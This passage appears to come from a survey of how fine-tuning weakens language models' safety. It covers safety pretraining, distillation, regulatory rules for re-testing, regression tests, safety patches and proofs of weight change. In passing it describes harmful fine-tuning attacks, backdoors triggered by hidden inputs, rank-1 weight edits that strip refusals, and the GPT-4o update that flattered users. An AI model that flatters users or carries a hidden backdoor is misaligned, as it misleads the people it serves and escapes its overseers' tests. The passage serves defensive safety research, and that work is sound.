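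*DataRx* (2026) also found that the higher learning rate reduced safety more but gave better accuracy on most tasks. A developer who tunes only for accuracy will therefore tend to pick the higher rate. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models in that study, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate.

The damage from fine-tuning is hard to predict from the data alone. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca hardly affected Llama3 but severely damaged Qwen2.5. Filtering out the riskiest fifth of the examples helped, though not always enough. After fine-tuning on filtered Dolly data, Llama3 complied with 60% of the requests on one list, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning.

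Fine-tuning can also change the style of a model's answers enough to affect the judge's scores. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) therefore advises developers to score harmless prompts with the same judge and to repeat the safety tests in every language the model will serve. It also suggests adding five copies each of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the fine-tuning data.

### Rewriting the pretraining data

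Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that post-training only covers up harmful behaviour that a model has already learned from the web. They changed the pretraining data instead. Two classifiers scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They treated the documents as follows:

1. They kept documents with a score of 0.
2. For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to add context and explain the risks. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
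3. For scores of 4 and 5, a language model wrote a dialogue in which somebody makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and gives a reason.
4. A language model then turned these dialogues into educational articles, which the researchers call moral education.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this data and gave them all safety post-training. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured ASR. The last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability.

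| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe documents only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% | Not given |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing unsafe documents from the pretraining data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but the refusal dialogues lowered the attack success rate more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1.

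In a further version, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe text so the model learned to associate the marker with harm. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this association. It keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow. Training with the marker brought ASR down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during post-training.

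### SafeLM and SmolLM2 after the same post-training

Maini and colleagues released SafeLM-1.7B. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with SmolLM2-1.7B, a Hugging Face model with the same architecture and ordinary pretraining. Both models received the same safety post-training, then one pass through GSM8K. The table gives ASR before and after the GSM8K training.

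| List of requests | SmolLM2 | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 3.1% → 15.0% | 0.6% → 2.2% |
| TDC | 2.0% → 20.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% → 17.0% | 0.0% → 1.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.2% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Average | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

Before training on mathematics, the two models looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, SmolLM2's average attack success rate was 11.6 points higher, and SafeLM's was only 0.6 points higher. The average gives every list the same weight, although, judging by the percentages, TDC has 50 requests and AdvBench has 520. Across all 990 requests, SmolLM2 complied with 17 before the training and 99 after it, while SafeLM complied with 2 before and 8 after.

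The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Maini and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics, while Shang and colleagues measured 0.8% for what appears to be the same pretraining recipe. Both groups used the same four lists, so the difference probably comes from how they fine-tuned the models and generated the answers.

### When to introduce the safety data

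In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One received this safety data from the start (0%). Two others trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens before receiving it. The last trained only on safe documents throughout (100%).

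The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. In ordinary sampling, the model picked each token at random from its ten most probable choices. The researchers trained versions with the marker for use with SafeBeam, the alternative method.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
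| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that trained only on safe documents was the least safe, in line with Maini and colleagues' result.

Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data may interfere with learning basic language, while SafeBeam needs the model to have as much training with the marker as possible. In support of the second idea, a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe text best when it used the internal features of the model that had seen the marker from the start.

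Starting later also means training on less safety data. The 20% model trained on 480 billion tokens of the new mixture, and the 60% model on 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this data, so timing must matter too. However, none of their models trained on ordinary web text first. The study therefore provides little evidence about how late a developer could introduce safety data to a model with ordinary pretraining.

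Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, address that question more directly. They took a one-billion-parameter model partly trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on 500 million more. One copy got ordinary web text and another got safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both then had the same post-training. After the first stage, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse, they refused about equally often. The second stage, which trained them to favour answers that another AI model had rated more highly, lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 for the safety copy.

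The safety text worked better when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first. This is compatible with Sam and colleagues' results, because once their models started receiving safety data, they continued to receive it until the end of pretraining.

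The benefit shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of the model's training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. If the share determines the benefit, reaching 1% for SmolLM2 would take about 110 billion tokens. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on tests of ability. The two copies differed little when a classifier judged how harmful the answers were instead of whether the model had refused.

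### Why only one comparison shows a loss of ability

In Shang and colleagues' tests, SafeLM did far worse than SmolLM2 on general ability. The last column shows what a model would score by guessing.

| Test | SmolLM2 | SafeLM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 49.6% | 26.6% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 45.8% | 21.1% | 20% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 5.3% | About 0% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 64.9% | 56.7% | 50% |
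| Average | 48.0% | 27.4% | |

The amount of training is a more likely cause of this gap than safety pretraining, the cause Shang and colleagues give. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* gives a budget of 600 billion tokens. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model on about 11 trillion tokens, 18 times as many, including specialised mathematics, code and instruction data.

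Sam and colleagues gave their models equal training budgets and found no obvious loss in test performance from introducing safety data early. The models averaged 37.2% on seven tests when the safety data began at the start of pretraining, 36.7% when it began 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% at 100%. Most of the small advantage of starting early comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

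Their study has no model trained on unaltered web text, so it cannot show by itself that safety data does not reduce general capabilities. Maini and colleagues include such a model in the first row of their table. It averaged 42.8%, and their model trained with the full set of rewritten data averaged 42.9%. The model trained on unaltered data also scored close to guessing on MMLU, at 27.4%, so the rewriting did not cause SafeLM's low score there. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to an existing pretraining mixture, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

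These comparisons are also limited because a test cannot detect much loss in performance when every model scores near chance. A loss might still appear in a SafeLM trained on trillions of tokens, but none of these studies included one.

Maini and colleagues' results suggest that SafeLM's low ASR is not explained by its low ability. A weak model may be unable to give a harmful answer, but their model trained on unaltered data was just as weak and still complied with 38.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

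### Distilling pretrained safety into an ordinary model

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for every model. In October 2026, Shang and colleagues reported a way to retrofit SafeLM's durable refusals by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher was the SafeLM base model and the student was the SmolLM2 base model. The prompts came from SafeLM's safety data. For each prompt, training works as follows:

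1. The student generates a continuation of up to 256 tokens.
2. At every position in that continuation, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the student's text so far.
3. The trainer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

The method is called on-policy distillation because the student generates the text. It corrects the student in situations that arise in the student's own text, including ones that the teacher would rarely produce.

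Let $p_l(v)$ be the student's probability for token v at position l, and $q_l(v)$ the teacher's. The safety loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{on}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\right],$$

averaged over the prompts and the student's continuations. To save computation, the inner sum covers only the student's 16 most probable tokens, with both sets of probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

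The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that has a very low probability under the teacher. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one beginning a harmful answer and one beginning a refusal. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.15.

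The teacher is a base model without instruction training, so matching it alone could make the student a worse assistant. Shang and colleagues therefore add the ordinary training loss on the post-training data, $\ell_{\mathrm{util}}$:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{on}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{util}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

They chose 0.7 by trying several values. With a larger student, Llama-3.2-3B, dropping the second term lowered average ability from 51.1% to 47.4%. ASR also rose more after the mathematics, by 13.5 points instead of 9.9, perhaps because the post-training data includes refusals.

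The table compares versions of SmolLM2 that had different training, with SafeLM in the last row.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Rise, points | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| Distilled from post-trained SmolLM2 | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| Distilled from SafeLM, teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| Distilled from SafeLM, student's text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
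| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |

Distillation from SafeLM on text the student generated cut the rise in ASR by more than half. The second row shows that distillation alone does not help and that the choice of teacher matters. The third row suggests that the student has to generate the text itself, but that version also reversed the direction of the divergence, so either change could explain the difference. None of the distilled models is nearly as durable as SafeLM itself.

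The student kept SmolLM2's ability and gained part of SafeLM's durability. Its average ability was 48.2%, far above the teacher's 27.4% but almost the same as the 48.0% SmolLM2 had with post-training alone. The student's score therefore shows only that distillation did not reduce ability.

Distillation is harder when the two models divide text into tokens differently, because a word may be one token for the teacher and two for the student. Shang and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens that cover the same stretch of text and compared the groups. With Llama-3.2-3B as the student, ASR after the mathematics training was 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for post-training alone. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%, though the distilled 8B model did slightly worse on JailbreakBench. Pairing tokens by position instead raised the 3B model's ASR to 23.6%.

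The method also worked on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Fine-tuning the model on science questions raised its attack success rate from 0% to 8.8%, compared with 33.3% when the model had received ordinary safety fine-tuning instead. Shang and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged, so they didn't address altered pictures, the threat that adversarial training of CLIP's encoder targets.

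### Deliberately harmful fine-tuning and safety reflection

SafeLM's advantage depends on the later fine-tuning data being mostly harmless. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on a different list of requests.

| Harmful share of the data | Post-training only | Distilled student | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.4% | 21.4% | Not given |
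| 10% | 57.4% | 51.0% | Not given |
| 20% | About the same as the student | No clear advantage | 23.2% |
| 40% | About the same as the student | No clear advantage | 40.8% |

The student's advantage disappeared at 20%, while SafeLM remained much safer. In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM lost its advantage too in a harsher test. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, its ASR was above 75%, as was that of a model with ordinary pretraining. With SafeBeam, it was still above 60%. These figures are the share of answers that a language model judged to be unsafe compliance. For attacks on the prompt, Li and colleagues also report a looser measure, which counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase.

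They argue that making the pretraining data safe is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. To test this, they invented a small world of drugs and effects in which the only harmful statements are those that tell somebody which drug would cause a given bad effect. A small model pretrained without any such statements still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning, presumably because it could reverse statements about side effects. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings left ASR at 62.0%. Removing every mention of bad effects brought ASR close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

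Their alternative, safety reflection pretraining, teaches the model to check its own text. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, use a small classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe, and insert the label after the segment. After an unsafe label, they also insert the end-of-text token so the model learns to stop. The post-training data follows the same format.

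Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens. Its attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. A second model learned to make these checks only during post-training. It resisted attacks about as well after fine-tuning on mathematics, but soon stopped making the checks under harmful fine-tuning. Adding reflection after pretraining may therefore be enough to protect against harmless fine-tuning.

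Both low figures depend on two measures that a provider cannot enforce once it publishes the model's weights. The provider mixes a few examples from the original post-training into each user's fine-tuning data and makes every answer begin with a safety check. Without them, the ASR of Li and colleagues' model rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

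## When a modified model must be tested again

An update can void a certificate or weaken a model's refusals, but repeating every test after every update takes time and money, so regulators must decide which changes require a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, this depends on whether the change affects a system's purpose or compliance and, for general-purpose models, on how much computation the update uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on some changes with the agency in advance.

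### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers may have to guard against.

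Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change to a system already on the market that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose that the assessment covered.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn while in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

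These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left both provisions unchanged. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

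Systems already on the market on those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives providers a reason not to modify old models. For example, adversarial fine-tuning that makes an old classifier harder to fool might count as a significant change, and the provider would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

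Suppose a company sells software that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays, and fine-tunes it on images from a new type of scanner. Once the rules apply, the update will not be a substantial modification if the company planned for this kind of retraining and described it in the original assessment. If it did not, and the update affects accuracy or robustness enough to put compliance in question, the company will need a new assessment. It will also need one if it extends the software to children when the original assessment covered only adults.

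Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Using the system to judge existing employees for promotion and adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. The paper leaves open whether several smaller changes would count, such as retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

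Assessing each system separately can also miss a problem. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes its scores to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and watch for complications. The first provider recalibrates its model under a plan fixed in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores on a different scale from those used in their tests, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

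Whoever makes the change is responsible for the new assessment. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies the X-ray software becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE also points out that providers can do more of the work at the start by making the first assessment broad, which leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

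### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models, whatever their eventual use. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model could become the provider of a new one. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold for this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, it has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

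If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, fixed thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

SmolLM2-1.7B, the model from the safety experiments above, shows how high the one-third threshold is. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens come to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, just above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough guide to what counts as a general-purpose model. Passing the threshold would take fine-tuning on about 3.7 trillion tokens. One pass through the roughly 7,500 training problems in the GSM8K mathematics set made SmolLM2 comply with almost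 six times as many harmful requests, but even at 500 tokens per problem, that pass is only about a millionth of the threshold.

The threshold is therefore almost useless for deciding whether a model needs new safety tests. It is meant to determine who has a provider's duties, and the Commission set it high to spare most developers. A developer whose fine-tuning falls below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system, for example by building a recruitment tool on the model.

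The threshold also applies only when someone modifies another provider's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, it legally remains the same model however much it is changed, though the provider must keep the documentation up to date.

### Change control plans in the United States

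Manufacturers of moderate-risk medical devices in the United States usually obtain clearance through a submission called a 510(k), which shows the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Federal regulations require a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The standard fee was about $26,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. This is slow and expensive for a developer who wants to retrain a model every few months.

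In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

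1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

For the X-ray software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners but not a new architecture or new groups of patients. It might require the updated model to find at least 90% of tumours in a test set kept apart from training, without raising the false-alarm rate by more than two percentage points. If the fine-tuned model finds 92% and meets the limit on false alarms, the company records the results and releases the update. If it finds 87%, the company cannot release it under the plan. Using the model on children would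 require a new submission, however good the results.

A plan like this can catch only the problems it tests for. Accuracy on ordinary pictures can rise while robustness falls, as happened late in fine-tuning on the Caltech256 photographs. If the X-ray plan didn't test the model under attack, an updated model could pass every check and still be much easier to fool than before.

The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, an outside body will carry out an equivalent review for many medical devices, but providers of recruitment software will assess their own systems, including planned changes.

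### Safety regression tests

Software developers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to check that nothing has stopped working, a practice called regression testing. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list safety regression tests among the defences against harmful fine-tuning data and adapters, alongside scanning adapters and signing updates. For a language model, such a test could work like this:

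1. Choose a fixed list of harmful requests, harmless requests that look similar, and tests of ability. Set the largest acceptable decline in each before running anything.
2. Run the old and new versions with the same settings, and score both with the same judge.
3. Compare the two versions request by request, and hold back the update if the decline is too large.

The third step matters because most requests get the same result from both versions. Suppose that out of 500 harmful requests, the new version complies with ten that the old one refused, and refuses three that the old one answered. Only these 13 requests help show whether the update made the model less safe. If the update had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time. The developer would need a longer list of requests to be confident that safety has declined.

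A fixed list of tests cannot find every problem. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, so tests without that trigger miss the backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning seldom works against attacks at another. A developer who adds a defence during fine-tuning should therefore also test against tampering before and after fine-tuning.

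The list may also leave out the behaviour that the update changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

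Developers do not necessarily repeat their most extensive tests after every update. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. A single small update would not normally have triggered an assessment.

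There are few public figures on the resources needed for re-testing. In one of the image studies above, Ngnawé and colleagues took far longer to test a model with AutoAttack than to fine-tune it. For language models, some of the best figures come from a study of safety patches.

### Safety patches for fine-tuned models

Somebody who downloads a fine-tuned model may have neither the data nor the budget to repeat its safety training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a patch that needs no training. They make it once from the original instruction-tuned model and apply it to any model fine-tuned from that original. The main version works as follows:

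1. Run the original model on harmful and harmless prompts, and record its internal features at the end of each prompt.
2. In each layer, subtract the average features for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Scale the result to length 1 and call it v.
3. Change certain weight matrices W in that layer by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, the patch increases the component of each matrix's output along v by 20%. This strengthens the features that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The user can remove the patch at any time.

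Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 15 public benchmarks and compared it with two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock. Every score in the table runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The first column measures resistance to harmful requests in general, and the second measures resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks. The third measures how often the model answers harmless requests instead of refusing them.

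| Model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | Ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight derived models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With the patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
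| Four derived models | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| With the patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

On the Llama models, the patch restores more resistance to harmful requests than the models had lost. It does not restore their lost ability, and the models refuse slightly more harmless requests. RESTA has the same average, but its results are balanced differently. A test of only resistance to harmful requests would have given SafetyLock almost as high a score as RESTA and missed the damage SafetyLock did elsewhere.

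Individual models differ widely from these averages. One of the eight "derived" Llama models is the base model, which never had the original's safety training. Excluding this model reduces the average loss of resistance to harmful requests from 4.9 points to 3.1. The other seven range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The patch lowered the four-part average for three of the eight models by 1.1 to 2.0 points. On four models derived from the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, it raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 7.6, and the overall average fell slightly. A user therefore has to test each model with and without the patch.

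The scores are uncertain. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. For some groups of models, the patch appeared to improve safety when scored by all three judges but to reduce it when scored by a single judge. Han and Takahashi also took the prompts for making and testing the patch from the same benchmarks, and they did not try attacks designed to defeat it. Before relying on the patch, a user would need to test it on benchmarks that weren't used to make it, run such attacks and have people check a sample of the judges' decisions.

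These tests take far longer than making the patch. Computing v takes one or two minutes on a single older GPU. The evaluation runs about 5,000 prompts through each model twice, with and without the patch, and three judges score each answer. Across the study, each judge scored 275,966 answers.

### Proving how far the weights have moved

If re-testing is expensive, a fine-tuner might instead prove that the update was small or simple. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed a way to do this without revealing the weights. The original provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment, a short code that fixes their weights without disclosing them. The fine-tuner then publishes a proof that the difference Δ between the two sets of weights stays within a declared limit. The scheme supports three kinds of limit on each block of weights:

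- Norm-bounded: the Frobenius norm of Δ is at most ε.
- Low-rank: Δ is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each a column of numbers times a row. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, produces updates like this.
- Sparse: at most k weights have changed.

The low-rank proof turns the matrix into a polynomial. If Δ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY, which factors into (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y), so its rank is 1. In general, a matrix of rank r gives a sum of r such products:

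$$P_{\Delta}(X,Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(X)\,g_k(Y).$$

The fine-tuner commits to the factors, and the verifier checks the equation at one random point. If the true rank is higher than r, the two sides are different polynomials, and they agree at a random point with probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096.

Shang and colleagues tested the scheme on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. The 1.7-megabyte proof took 6.2 minutes to make and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The check passed with a limit of rank 8 and failed with a limit of rank 4. The prototype only simulates part of the cryptography, so a real system could have quite different running times. Shang and colleagues also prove that short proofs are impossible for updates with no such structure, at least if security must hold against an attacker with unlimited computing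 power.

The norm proof is weaker than the paper suggests. The verifier multiplies each weight change by a random +1 or −1, adds up the results and checks that the total is below a threshold, repeating this 40 times. With the stated settings, the threshold is 4.4ε. If the fine-tuner changes only one weight, the total is always the size of that change, so a change of 4.4ε passes every time. The paper's theorem puts the limit at about 1.35ε because its proof treats an upper bound on a probability as a lower bound. At that 4.4ε threshold, the verifier should catch an evenly spread update of 1.5ε only about one time in eight. Shang and colleagues report catching 498 out of 500, so the prototype presumably uses a stricter check.

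Even a perfect proof would limit only the weights, not the model's behavior. Han and Takahashi's patch strengthens refusals by changing each matrix W by λv(vᵀW), which has rank 1. They warn that reversing the sign weakens refusals instead. The two updates have the same rank, norm and number of changed weights, so any limit on these that allows one also allows the other. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which rank-1 edits of this kind made Qwen chat models comply with up to about 80% of HarmBench requests.

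Small classifiers have the same problem. Pruning one weight of the two-input classifier described at the start changed one of its answers, yet the update would have passed a sparse proof with k = 1. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not constrain behaviour and recommend combining it with behavioural tests. The scheme could still help a regulator confirm that a company made only the kind of update it had declared, such as a rank-8 adaptation, before looking at the test results.

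A limit on weight changes can replace a test only if someone has proved how much change the original network can tolerate. Ugare and colleagues' theorem gives such a limit, δ, for changes to a network's last layer. A fine-tuner could use the sparse proof with k = 0 to show that the other layers are unchanged, and the norm proof to show that the last layer moved by less than δ. The user could then keep the old certificate without seeing the new weights. Because the norm check is loose, the fine-tuner would have to set ε to about δ/4.4.
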